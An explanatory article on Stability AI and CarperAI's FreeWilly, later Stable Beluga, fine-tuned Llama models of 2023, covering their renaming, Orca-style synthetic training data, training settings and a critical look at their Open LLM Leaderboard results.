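# FreeWilly and Stable Beluga: Stability AI and CarperAI's fine-tuned Llama models of 2023

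## What was released, by whom, and why the names changed

Stable Beluga 1 and Stable Beluga 2 are large language models that Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, published in July 2023 with its research lab CarperAI. For the first week they were called FreeWilly1 and FreeWilly2. Stability AI made them by further training two of Meta's models on 600,000 synthetic examples, meaning examples whose answers other language models had written. Stable Beluga 1 started from LLaMA 65B and Stable Beluga 2 from the next-generation Llama 2 70B. 65B and 70B are the numbers of parameters in billions; parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone could download the Stable Beluga models for research, but not for commercial use.

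In late July 2023, Stable Beluga 2 led a widely watched public ranking of open models. Epoch AI's page *Llama 2-70B* now ranks its base model, Llama 2 70B, 214th of the 248 models it tracks, level with a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 2 70B ranked fourth of nineteen on the day Meta released it.

### Base models, fine-tuning and human feedback

Stability AI built both models on base models from Meta. A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. It contains a great deal of information, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a later Meta base model, Llama 3.1 405B, and the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the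 governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar, like a badly scraped web page.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same training procedure on different text. Developers show the model prompts paired with the answers it should give, and the model learns to predict those answers piece by piece. *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, the guide to CarperAI's main software library, gives a tiny example in which the prompt is "Question: 1 + 2 Answer:" and the answer is "3". After training on enough of these pairs, the model will usually answer a new question.

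Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally follows SFT and relies on comparisons between answers. Lambert imagines a user panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking; another sympathises first, then suggests a single quick run-through. A person marks the better reply. Developers use many such judgments to train a separate reward model, whose scores stand in for human approval. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In 2023 the standard algorithm for this step was proximal policy optimization (PPO).

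SFT trains a model to match one particular text, a token at a time. Lambert explains that RLHF works on whole responses and also trains the model to avoid certain kinds of answer. RLHF needs much more computing, data and time.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) had made the case for the full procedure with the InstructGPT models. In its example, the older GPT-3 responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with more requests, such as one to explain the theory of gravity, while InstructGPT began to tell the story. People OpenAI hired to compare outputs preferred those of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But OpenAI did not release the weights, which left room for another lab to do the same work in public.

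### CarperAI before the release

CarperAI grew out of EleutherAI, a research collective that began on the chat platform Discord in 2020 and became known for open models in the manner of GPT-3. In an early 2024 interview, Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, Castricato, who led CarperAI, said that he and a colleague, Alex Havrilla, had wanted to run RLHF experiments but found the existing library, TRL, buggy and abandoned. They made their own copy to add support for DeepSpeed, a tool for spreading training across many processors, and meant to contribute the change back. They ended up rewriting the whole library with EleutherAI's computing cluster in mind. The rewritten library was trlX, and they decided to create an organisation around it only after it was built.

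The trlX repository dates from 3 October 2022, according to the index Ecosyste.ms. CarperAI wrote in its launch announcement that it had released trlX the week before, so the lab probably launched that autumn. It called itself the newest lab within EleutherAI and announced plans for an open language model, trained with RLHF to follow instructions, that academics and small companies could study and build on. Among its partners, Scale AI and Humanloop would help collect the human judgments, and Hugging Face would host the finished model. In *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*, Habib added that the model would have 70 billion parameters and that CarperAI would train it from scratch on Stability AI's supercomputer. EleutherAI's own largest model at the time had 20 billion parameters.

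Accounts of who owned CarperAI differ somewhat. The lab described itself as part of EleutherAI, while Habib, a co-founder of Humanloop, was already calling it a subsidiary of Stability AI. In March 2023 EleutherAI listed Castricato among the people who had left to start their own organisations. Castricato's account plausibly reconciles these descriptions, saying that the group formed around EleutherAI's machines and joined Stability AI shortly afterwards. Ownership was clearer by the time of the Stable Beluga release, when Stability AI referred to CarperAI as "its" lab.

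Most of the technical difficulty came from the models' size. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) point out in *trlX* that PPO requires a developer to hold the model in training, a frozen reference copy and the reward model in memory at once. The model in training also has to keep generating new answers, which can take up to ten times as long as updating the weights. Castricato told Interconnects that CarperAI typically used about 100 GPUs, the specialised chips used for such training, for models of 70 to 100 billion parameters. Even then, the team needed many tricks to make PPO work at all, such as training the component that estimates an answer's likely score on its own before training the rest. The team also had to keep moving the updated weights from the training software to the separate software that generated the answers, a problem Castricato did not think it ever solved very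 effectively.

CarperAI's library was used to train a public chatbot, StableVicuna, before Stable Beluga. The European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna* entry dates it to April 2023. With 13 billion parameters, it was much smaller than the model in the original plan, and it started from Vicuna, an existing fine-tuned version of LLaMA. But it went through every stage, which Stability AI described as further SFT on three collections of conversations and instructions, then a reward model trained with trlX on three collections of human preferences, and finally PPO, also with trlX. The company presented it as the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with RLHF.

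### A release without RLHF

It is somewhat surprising that a lab whose reputation rested on RLHF put its name to two large models that, by the developers' own description, were trained without it. Stability AI's *Meet Stable Beluga 1 and Stable Beluga 2* (2023) gives the training method as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model cards, *Stable Belgua 1* (the misspelling is on the card) and *Stable Beluga 2*, also describe SFT and no further training after it. They mention no reward model, human preference data or PPO. Stability AI gave no reason in the announcement or on the cards.

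SFT alone was common in 2023. When Stability AI introduced StableVicuna, it said that most open models stopped at SFT because RLHF was complicated, and Lambert recalls a period when many companies doubted they needed RLHF at all. Neither remark is about Stable Beluga or explains why it was trained without RLHF. CarperAI's own research suggests that the missing stage could matter. Havrilla and colleagues asked people to compare summaries of Reddit posts written by models of roughly 6 and 20 billion parameters. People preferred the summaries from models trained with PPO over those from SFT-only versions more than 70% of the time. But summarising is a narrow task, and the models were much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Stable Beluga, so the result doesn't show how much RLHF would have changed it.

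Stable Beluga 2 is the size Habib had announced for CarperAI's open model, but it was made differently. CarperAI planned to train its model from scratch and then refine it with human feedback, whereas Stable Beluga 2 is a Meta model fine-tuned on answers generated by other models.

### Ten days in July

Meta (2023) announced Llama 2 on 18 July. Stability AI uploaded the weights of its own version two days later, according to the change log of its *StableBeluga2* (2023) repository on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The training data was presumably ready before Meta's announcement, since two days leave little time for anything except training, and Stable Beluga 1 used the older LLaMA rather than Llama 2.

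On 21 July, Stability AI added a description and Meta's licence documents to the repository and announced both models. VentureBeat's *Stability AI unveils new FreeWilly language models* reported the news under the original names. Hugging Face reproduced the company's scores on its leaderboard benchmarks the same day.

Stability AI changed the repository again on 27 and 28 July, rewriting its description several times and uploading new files. On the 28th it deleted the Llama 2 licence, along with Meta's notice, use policy and responsible-use guide. The revised announcement, dated 28 July, gives the new names and a new Stable Beluga Research License. Stability AI also put the revised text at the old FreeWilly web address, so links from the first week now lead to the Stable Beluga announcement.

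Two smaller models that had not been part of the FreeWilly announcement appeared during the changeover. The logs of Stability AI's *StableBeluga-7B* (2023) and *StableBeluga-13B* (2023) show that their weights were uploaded on 27 July. Both are Llama models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters respectively. Three of the family's four models come as ordinary weights. For Stable Beluga 1, Stability AI published only a weight delta, the difference between its weights and those of LLaMA 65B, so users must already have Meta's model and add the two together with a script before they can run it.

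The card for Stable Beluga 2 lists five people for researchers to credit: Dakota Mahan, Ryan Carlow, Louis Castricato, Nathan Cooper and Christian Laforte. It names only Stability AI as the developer, although the announcement also credits CarperAI. Castricato is the clearest personal link between the models and the RLHF work, since he is also an author of the trlX paper. His biography in *trlX* (Castricato, 2023), a one-page conference abstract with nearly the same title as the full paper, describes him as formerly head of large language models at Stability AI and team lead at CarperAI. By December 2023, when the abstract appeared, he was a research scientist at EleutherAI. He told Interconnects that he had left in the summer of 2023 because he missed being an engineer. He did not give the month, so it is unclear whether he was still at the company when the models came out.

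### From FreeWilly to Stable Beluga

The first name, FreeWilly, was a play on Orca, the name of a Microsoft model that learned from the step-by-step explanations of a stronger model. Microsoft researchers had published a paper on Orca earlier that summer, and Stability AI had borrowed its method. *Free Willy* is a 1993 film about a boy and a captive orca. VentureBeat explained the wordplay in July, and Stability AI later confirmed it, calling the name a homage to the films that also referred to the Orca paper.

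Stability AI said there were "multiple reasons" for dropping the name FreeWilly but gave only the one it called the most notable. It wrote that belugas are gentler than the fierce orca, or killer whale, and that the gentler name suited models "optimized for 'harmlessness'". The announcement includes little evidence of harmlessness beyond a mention of internal red-teaming, in which the company's staff tried to provoke bad answers.

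The company also described FreeWilly as an internal code-name. That is hard to reconcile with the first week, when it presented the models to the press and the public as FreeWilly1 and FreeWilly2. The new names also fit with Stable Diffusion and StableVicuna, although Stability AI did not give this as a reason for the change. The orca reference remains in the cards for both renamed models, which say that Stability AI trained them on an "Orca-style" dataset.

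## How the training data and the fine-tuning worked

Stability AI borrowed its method from Orca, a 13-billion-parameter Microsoft model from June 2023. Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues argued in *Orca* that small models trained on a larger model's answers tended to pick up its style without its reasoning. They therefore collected longer answers in which OpenAI's GPT-4 set out its steps, with ChatGPT as an assistant. Researchers call the model that writes the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student.

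### Learning from explained answers

*Orca 2* (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues, 2023) calls this method explanation tuning and names Stable Beluga among the models that used it. Developers start with many questions and tasks, attach a system instruction to each (a general direction such as "think step-by-step"), and send both to the teacher. They keep the system instruction, the question and the teacher's whole answer as one training example, and the student learns to predict the answer from the other two. A teacher usually answers the same question differently under different system instructions, so developers can get several training examples from one question.

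Here is an invented example. A shop sells bread rolls in bags of six. Nina needs 40 rolls and already has 13. How many bags must she buy? A bare answer would be "5", while an explained answer might be "Nina needs 40 − 13 = 27 more rolls. Four bags hold 24, which is too few. Five bags hold 30, so she must buy 5."

SFT makes the teacher's answer more probable by minimising

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | s, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

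where s is the system instruction, x is the question and yₜ is the answer's token number t (a token is a word or part of a word). For the bare answer, the sum has essentially one term, for "5". A student that forgets the 13 rolls Nina already has and a student that rounds down to four bags both get the same correction, and nothing in it shows where either went wrong. A lucky guess also scores as well as a correct calculation. The explained answer adds terms for the 27, for the comparison with 24 and for the fifth bag, so training can correct each step. After training, the student will also tend to write "27" before it reaches the final number, and can use it in predicting the rest.

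A teacher model's explanation can still be wrong or contradict the model's answer. Mitra and colleagues asked GPT-4 to put five jumbled sentences in order under four different system instructions. It got the order wrong with the default instruction and came closer when told to think step by step. When told to explain its answer, it gave the wrong order and then an explanation that set out the right one. It answered correctly only with a detailed instruction written for that kind of task. Stability AI did not publish its system instructions or say whether it checked its teacher models' answers for mistakes.

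### The four collections of instructions

Stability AI said its dataset was roughly 10% the size of Orca's. It took the instructions from four datasets created by Enrico Shippole (COT, NIV2, FLAN 2021 and T0) and removed examples that came from evaluation benchmarks. The names match four parts of a much larger Google compilation, described in *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023), which was assembled from most of the public instruction datasets of the time.

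FLAN 2021 is the oldest part. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, took 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation, reading comprehension and sentiment analysis, and wrote ten instruction templates for each. Some templates reversed the task, so a dataset for judging whether a film review was favourable could also supply requests to write a review.

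T0 includes similar tasks with more varied wording. For *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), Sanh, Webson and colleagues invited other researchers to write the prompts, and 36 people in eight countries did so. By the time the paper appeared, the wider pool had 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. Google's version of T0 leaves out datasets already in FLAN 2021.

NIV2 is the second version of Natural Instructions, which Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built with 88 contributors and described in *Super-NaturalInstructions*. It has 1,616 tasks of 76 types and about five million examples. Each task has a written definition, averaging 57 words, and usually examples of right and wrong answers.

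COT stands for chain of thought, and its examples already include written reasoning. In OpenOrca's *The WHOLE FLAN Collection!*, a public copy of the Google compilation, the COT files take up about 170 megabytes out of nearly 300 gigabytes. But when Longpre and colleagues left COT out of the training data for a 3-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 33.9 to 18.2 on a set of hard tasks that called for written reasoning.

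Most of the original answers in the other three collections are short, often a label such as "yes", "no" or "maybe". Orca-style data keeps the questions and replaces those answers with explanations from a teacher model. Stability AI did not say how many of its 600,000 examples came from each collection.

The company also said that its data sources differed from Microsoft's, although Mitra and colleagues list the same four parts of the Flan Collection as the source of Orca's questions. Stability AI may have meant that it used Shippole's copies, or that it drew different examples from them.

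### The unnamed teachers

VentureBeat reported that Stability AI had used two other language models, one to generate 500,000 examples and the other to generate 100,000. Neither VentureBeat nor Stability AI named them. Orca's data had the same five-to-one ratio, with five million answers from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4. Stability AI may have used the same pair, or another pair in which one model was cheaper and the other stronger, but the ratio is weak evidence for either. Others who set out to copy Orca were more open about which models they used. Hartford's *Dolphin* reports about one million answers from GPT-4 and 3.5 million from GPT-3.5.

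The choice of teacher can change the result considerably. *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024) compared 20 teachers across five base models and found that the most capable model isn't always the best teacher. The size of the student matters too. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small students tended to gain more from short explanations and large students from long ones. Without the teachers' names, other developers cannot repeat Stability AI's work, judge how much of the models' performance came from the teachers, or tell whether the teachers' owners allowed this use of their outputs.

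### The training settings

Stability AI's model card for Stable Beluga 2 lists two training sets, "Orca pt1 packed" and "Orca pt2 unpacked". The numbering suggests that the company trained on one and then the other, just as Microsoft trained Orca 2 on ChatGPT's answers before GPT-4's. The two parts may be the 500,000 and 100,000 examples that VentureBeat reported, but Stability AI confirmed neither this nor the training order.

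Packing saves computation by combining several training examples into one sequence. Training software works on sequences of a fixed maximum length, and most examples are much shorter. Without packing, each example has its own sequence, and developers fill the remaining space with meaningless padding. This wastes space but keeps the example apart from unrelated text. Mitra and colleagues packed examples into sequences of up to 4,096 tokens for Orca 2. Stability AI used both packed and unpacked training but did not explain why.

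The batch size, the number of sequences that the software processes before it adjusts the weights, was 256 for the packed set and 512 for the unpacked one. Since a packed sequence holds several examples, a packed batch may well have contained more examples than an unpacked one.

The learning rate controls how far each adjustment moves the weights. For both sets it rose over 100 warm-up steps to a peak of 3e-5, or 0.00003, and then fell along a cosine curve to 3e-6. If T is the number of steps after the warm-up and t is the number completed so far, the usual formula is

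rate = 3e-6 + ½ × (3e-5 − 3e-6) × (1 + cos(πt/T))

The learning rate is still about 2.6e-5 after a quarter of the steps, then falls to 1.65e-5 at the halfway point and about 7e-6 at three quarters before levelling off. Training therefore changes the model more in the early steps than in the late ones. The peak rate was an ordinary choice, as Wei and colleagues had used 3e-5 for a model with 137 billion parameters. But the warm-up may have been long for the unpacked set. If that set had 100,000 examples, one pass took about 195 steps, and the warm-up took up half of them.

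The AdamW algorithm calculates the adjustments. For each weight, it keeps a running average of recent gradients, which indicate the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the error, and another average of their squares. It uses both averages to keep the steps for different weights similar in size. The card's "betas", 0.9 and 0.95, are the fractions of the two old averages, respectively, that AdamW keeps at each step. AdamW also pulls each weight slightly towards zero, which is called weight decay, but at Stability AI's setting of 1e-6 this would have had almost no effect.

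BF16 is a number format that uses 16 bits instead of the standard 32, which halves the memory each number needs. It covers about the same range of values with fewer digits of precision. The card describes the training as mixed-precision, which means the software used BF16 for much of the arithmetic and a more precise format where rounding errors would do harm.

The model card does not give the number of passes through the data, the hardware or the training time. Orca 2 allows a rough estimate of the time. Mitra and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model for three passes through five million examples in about 40 hours on 32 GPUs. If training time grows in proportion to model size and the number of examples, three passes through 600,000 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 26 hours on the same machines. Stability AI could therefore have trained Stable Beluga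 2 in the two days between Meta's release of Llama 2 and the upload of the weights.

### The prompt format

A fine-tuned model learns the layout of its training examples along with their content, so it usually works best when users copy that layout. The card for Stable Beluga 2 specifies three headings: "### System:" for the system instruction, "### User:" for the request, and "### Assistant:" for the model's answer. The system instruction in the card's sample code describes the model as "an AI that follows instructions extremely well" and includes directions to be safe and do nothing illegal.

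This does not match the announcement, in which Stability AI wrote that it had fine-tuned Stable Beluga 1 in "standard Alpaca format" and presented Stable Beluga 2 as similar. Alpaca was an earlier fine-tuned version of LLaMA from Stanford, and its format uses different headings, Instruction and Response. OpenOrca, a group that was rebuilding Microsoft's dataset in public, used that format for its first model. Stability AI may have used the name loosely, since both layouts mark their headings with three hash signs. But the Alpaca format has no separate place for the system instruction, which is part of every Orca-style example, so the card is the safer guide for anyone running Stable Beluga 2.

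### Whether a tenth of the data was enough

Stability AI trained the models on a tenth as many examples as Orca used, and claimed that their performance validated its approach to synthetic data. The comparison with Orca cannot support this claim, because the Stable Beluga models were about five times Orca's size and Stable Beluga 2 also started from a newer base model. The larger models might have beaten Orca even with a poor dataset or hardly any fine-tuning.

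A proper test would hold the base model fixed and change only the data. Stability AI could have trained Llama 2 70B on 60,000, 600,000 and six million examples, or on the same 600,000 questions with bare answers instead of explained ones. It published no such comparison. Longpre and colleagues had published one six months earlier. They fine-tuned the same 3-billion-parameter model on several instruction collections, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, ranged from 35.6 to 50.3 depending on the collection. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) kept the amount of data fixed and varied its source. It trained a small model on 148 worked solutions from either a simple algorithm or a leading AI model, and the small model did better when trained on the algorithm's solutions.

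The best evidence that a small Orca-style dataset can be effective came from OpenOrca, which trained LLaMA 13B, a model of the same family and size as Orca, on 200,000 GPT-4 answers for less than $200. OpenOrca tested the model on two sets of hard reasoning tasks and measured about 60% of the improvement that Microsoft had reported for Orca over Vicuna, an earlier chatbot, with about a thirtieth of Orca's examples. The remaining gap suggests that Orca's additional data helped, although OpenOrca had also filtered its examples differently.

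*LIMA* reports remarkably strong performance from LLaMA 65B, the base of Stable Beluga 1, after fine-tuning on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. Stability AI used 600,000 examples. If a base model of that size needs so few examples to become a good assistant, good results from 600,000 do not show that Stability AI's examples were especially efficient.

The company's claim about cost is also weaker than it sounds. Stability AI wrote that the smaller dataset significantly reduced the cost and carbon footprint of training compared with Orca, and VentureBeat repeated this in stronger terms. Stability AI did need only a tenth as many answers from its teacher models, but its own models were about five times the size of Orca, so each example took about five times as much computing to train on. If the examples were similar in length and the number of passes was the same, each Stable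 Beluga model would have needed roughly half of Orca's training computation, and the two together about as much as Orca.

### Synthetic data and model collapse

VentureBeat suggested that the models' good performance showed synthetic data might be an answer to "model collapse". The best-known work on this problem is by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which had circulated in an earlier version since 2023. They studied what happens when developers train a model on another model's output, use the new model to generate the next training set, and repeat.

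*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the process formally. The first model learns from a real dataset, D₀, and generates a new dataset, D₁. The second model learns only from D₁ and generates D₂, and so on. Rare material is the most likely to be lost. For example, if one sentence in a thousand mentioned a certain obscure bird, a generated dataset of 1,000 sentences would have about a 37% chance of leaving the bird out. A model that learned only from that dataset could not recover the bird, and neither could any later model. Such small losses accumulate over generations.

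Stability AI trained only one generation of models on synthetic answers. The teachers were separate models, presumably stronger at least at following instructions, so the students could gain abilities from them. A model that learns from its own output has no such teacher. Stable Beluga's questions came from datasets built largely by people, and Meta had already trained the base models on enormous collections of text. Fine-tuning on 600,000 synthetic answers adjusted what those models had learned, rather than training them from scratch on synthetic text alone.

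*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) later suggested that keeping the original data helps prevent collapse. Its models collapsed when each generation's synthetic data replaced the real data, but not when the synthetic data was added to it. To test VentureBeat's suggestion with a similar sequence of models, Stability AI would have had to train a new model on Stable Beluga 2's answers, train another on that model's answers, and check at each stage whether rare knowledge was disappearing. An average score on common benchmarks could easily fail to show this loss.

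Some definitions of model collapse apply even to a single round of training. *Position* (2025) identifies at least eight definitions in the research literature. *Context Collapse* (2026) explains that under the strictest, any increase in a model's expected error compared with training on real data alone counts as collapse. To test Stable Beluga against that standard, Stability AI would have had to fine-tune the same base model on human-written answers to the same questions, and it published no such comparison.

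## What the benchmark results showed

On 27 July 2023, Stable Beluga 2 ranked first and Stable Beluga 1 fourth on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models by their average score on the same four tests. Stability AI used this result as its main evidence for the models' quality. It also wrote that they excelled at intricate reasoning and at specialised problems in law and mathematics. The Decoder's *Stability AI's new open source LLM "FreeWilly" outperforms Meta's Llama 2* reported results equal to ChatGPT's on some logical tasks.

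Stability AI also published results on the tests that GPT4All, another open-model project, used to compare models, and on AGIEval. AGIEval takes its questions from exams written for people, such as college and law-school admission tests. The models did well on it except on SAT Math. Hugging Face checked only the results from the four leaderboard tests.

### The four tests

ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, consists of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, and the leaderboard used the harder of its two sets. Before each question, the testing software showed the model 25 solved examples.

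HellaSwag tests common sense by asking which ending best continues a short description. Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard* reproduces an item about a woman outside with a bucket and a dog trying to avoid a bath. In the correct ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. One of the wrong endings has her rinse the bucket with soap and blow-dry the dog's head. People get about 95% of HellaSwag items right, according to *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026).

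MMLU has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and one of them asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell.

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. One question asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and a model that has absorbed the folklore will favour arthritis. The leaderboard used a version called MC2, as a user worked out in reply to paopao0226's question *what kind of task does TruthfulQA eval?*. For each question, the software takes a list of true and false answers and calculates

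score = total probability of the true answers ÷ total probability of all the listed answers

MC2 gives partial credit, whereas the other three tests count right answers. If a model gives two true answers probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, and the false answers a total of 0.04, it scores 0.5.

### The near tie with GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, was the obvious target for open developers in 2023. Lee, Hunter and Ruiz added GPT-3.5's scores to a copy of the leaderboard in *Platypus* (2023). The table below compares them with the scores of Stable Beluga 2 and of Platypus2-70B, which Lee and colleagues fine-tuned from the same base model, Llama 2 70B.

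| Model | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Mean | Mean without TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Beluga 2 | 71.08 | 86.37 | 68.79 | 59.44 | 71.42 | 75.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.2 | 85.5 | 70.0 | 47.0 | 71.9 | 80.2 |
| Platypus2-70B | 70.65 | 87.15 | 70.08 | 52.37 | 70.06 | 76.0 |

On average, Stable Beluga 2 was half a point behind GPT-3.5, but the two models were close on just two of the tests, HellaSwag and MMLU. Stable Beluga 2 was 14 points behind on ARC and 12 points ahead on TruthfulQA, and these differences almost cancelled out. Without TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5's average was nearly five points higher.

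Both large differences are doubtful because nobody had run GPT-3.5 on the leaderboard's software. Stability AI took its comparison figures from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). For multiple-choice questions, OpenAI showed the model all the options and asked for the letter of the right one. For ARC, the leaderboard's software instead showed the model the question without the list of options and calculated how probable each option was as a continuation. It then adjusted for length so that longer answers were not at a disadvantage. Model cards such as TheBloke's *Llama-2-7B-GPTQ* list the result as "normalized accuracy".

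Some questions make little sense under the leaderboard's method because the model cannot see the alternative answers. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) gives the example "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" with "puppy" as one option. That answer is right if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but wrong if one of them is a horse, so the model has to guess. Borchmann used GPT-4o to classify the questions and estimated that 31% of questions in the harder ARC set were of this kind.

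Llama 2 70B scored 57.4 on ARC when Borchmann's software presented the answer choices separately and 79.6 when it presented them together. Borchmann gave the model no solved examples, so these figures do not transfer directly to the leaderboard. Still, the 22-point difference is larger than Stable Beluga 2's deficit to GPT-3.5 on ARC, so Stable Beluga 2 might well have matched GPT-3.5 there under OpenAI's method.

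Its lead on TruthfulQA is also uncertain. OpenAI leaves the test out of its main table of benchmark scores, and its report gives the results in a chart of "accuracy", which fits an older version of the test, MC1, better than MC2. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* explains that MC1 pairs one true answer with four or five false ones and checks which one the model gives the highest probability. If OpenAI used MC1, the scores of 59 and 47 measure different things. In *GPT-4 Eval Numbers (How is it known that TruthfulQA used MC2?)*, leoapolonio asked Hugging Face about this, and it replied that it didn't really look at GPT-4 because the leaderboard was for open models. In another thread, *Benchmarks for GPT-3.5 & GPT-4 for comparison*, a user objected that nobody outside OpenAI knew how it had run its tests.

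### One test, three scores

The same problem had already affected MMLU. In 2023, users noticed that LLaMA 65B, the base of Stable Beluga 1, scored much lower on the leaderboard than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face investigated in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* by running the same models through three programs meant to measure MMLU.

The original program, from the Berkeley team that created the test, compares only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. Stanford's program, HELM, has the model write its answer. If the most probable next word is not a letter but a word such as "Zygote", the model gets no credit, even if it ranked the correct letter above the other three. The leaderboard used a third program, EleutherAI's evaluation harness, which at that time compared the probabilities of complete answers, including both the letter and the text after it.

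LLaMA 65B scored 63.6% with the original program, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with the harness. Falcon 40B, a rival open model, beat LLaMA 65B by four points on the harness but lost to it by more than six on HELM.

EleutherAI's contributors had just rewritten the harness to match the original program, and Hugging Face was retesting every model when it published its findings. Stable Beluga 2's MMLU score of 68.79 almost certainly came from the new version. *Llama 2* (2023) reported that Llama 2 70B scored about five points higher on MMLU than LLaMA 65B, which would put Llama 2 70B near 69 on the new harness and near 54 on the old one.

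MMLU is probably the fairest of the four comparisons with GPT-3.5, since the new harness and OpenAI both showed the model all the answer options and looked for a letter as its answer. Stable Beluga 2 scored 1.2 points lower than GPT-3.5. Larger companies made comparisons that were less like-for-like than Stability AI's. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticised Google for comparing a Gemini Ultra score obtained with an elaborate prompting method to a GPT-4 score obtained with an ordinary one.

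Hugging Face reproduced the Stable Beluga scores on 21 July, which is good evidence that Stability AI reported them accurately. But it ran the same tests on the same weights, so any flaw in the tests would affect both sets of results. For example, a model that had memorised the answers would get the same high score again.

### How much the fine-tuning added

Stable Beluga 2 averaged about four points more than plain Llama 2 70B across four tests, according to The Decoder, but did slightly worse on MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge, despite 600,000 extra training examples. The gain, about 16 points in total, must therefore have come from ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA.

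Much of the parity with GPT-3.5 also predated Stability AI's fine-tuning. Meta's researchers had found that Llama 2 70B was close to GPT-3.5 on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but significantly behind in coding, which the leaderboard did not test.

TruthfulQA is more sensitive to fine-tuning than to what a model knows. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5 before RLHF, and much better afterwards. A model can also score well by accident. Henk717, in *I broke TruthQA by accident, should it be counted in the avg?*, described a model trained from scratch only on messages from a Discord server. It could only answer in broken sentences about KoboldAI, the software discussed there, yet it beat LLaMA 65B on TruthfulQA. Hugging Face replied that the test's right answers are unevenly distributed, so a model whose bias happens to match them can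 beat a stronger one. Stable Beluga 2 was far more capable than the Discord model, and its fine-tuning may have made it less likely to repeat myths, but its TruthfulQA score alone cannot show whether it did.

### Platypus

Platypus2-70B is the most useful comparison because it has the same base model as Stable Beluga 2 and was tested with the same software. Lee and colleagues wanted to see how well a model could do with a small, carefully chosen dataset. They took science, mathematics and logic questions from 11 public datasets. People had written about 90% of the questions, and the core was a collection of competition mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions. The researchers deleted exact duplicates, then used a program that compares meaning to find near duplicates, and kept the copy with the longer answer. This left about 25,000 questions, a twenty-fourth of the number Stability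 AI used.

They also saved computing with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the base model's weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the new table is

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

where B is a tall, narrow table and A a short, wide one. The rank r is the width of B and the height of A, and α controls how strongly the addition counts. A table of 8,000 by 8,000 holds 64 million numbers. At rank 16, the value Lee and colleagues chose, B and A hold only 256,000 between them. They adapted only some of the tables, so training changed just 0.2% as many numbers as the 70-billion-parameter model contains. It took 22 hours on four GPUs.

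Stable Beluga 2 beat Platypus2-70B by 1.4 points on average, and its lead came almost entirely from TruthfulQA, where it was seven points ahead. It also led by 0.43 points on ARC, which amounts to five questions out of 1,172. Platypus2-70B did better on HellaSwag and MMLU, and without TruthfulQA it was ahead by half a point on average.

On three of the four tests, a model trained on a much smaller set of mostly human-written questions scored about as well as Stable Beluga 2. This makes it hard to credit Stable Beluga 2's scores to anything special about Stability AI's synthetic data. The comparison is not a controlled test of the two datasets, though, since the developers also used different training settings and prompt formats.

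By 10 August, two weeks after Stability AI celebrated reaching first place, Stable Beluga 2 was sixth in Lee and colleagues' table of the leaderboard. Its official position was probably fifth, because the table ranked their own Camel-Platypus2-70B above it and Hugging Face had not yet tested that model. Another of their models, Platypus2-70B-instruct, now led with a score of 73.13. Three points separated first place from fifteenth, and most of the models in between were also versions of Llama 2 70B. Interconnects, whose author had worked on the leaderboard, warned in 2023 that companies hurt themselves by calling a model unequivocally good because it had just edged into first place.

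Lee and colleagues also used Stable Beluga 13B, one of the smaller Stable Beluga models, which Stability AI had made from Llama 2 13B. They merged it with the LoRA addition they had trained for the same base. A LoRA addition is separate from the base model, so developers can add it to any model whose tables have the same dimensions. The three models scored as follows on 10 August.

| Model | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Mean | Rank among 13B models |
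|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-Platypus2-13B (merged) | 62.71 | 82.29 | 58.30 | 52.52 | 63.96 | 1 |
| Stable Beluga 13B | 62.03 | 82.27 | 57.71 | 49.61 | 62.91 | 5 |
| Platypus2-13B | 61.26 | 82.56 | 56.70 | 44.86 | 61.35 | 20 |

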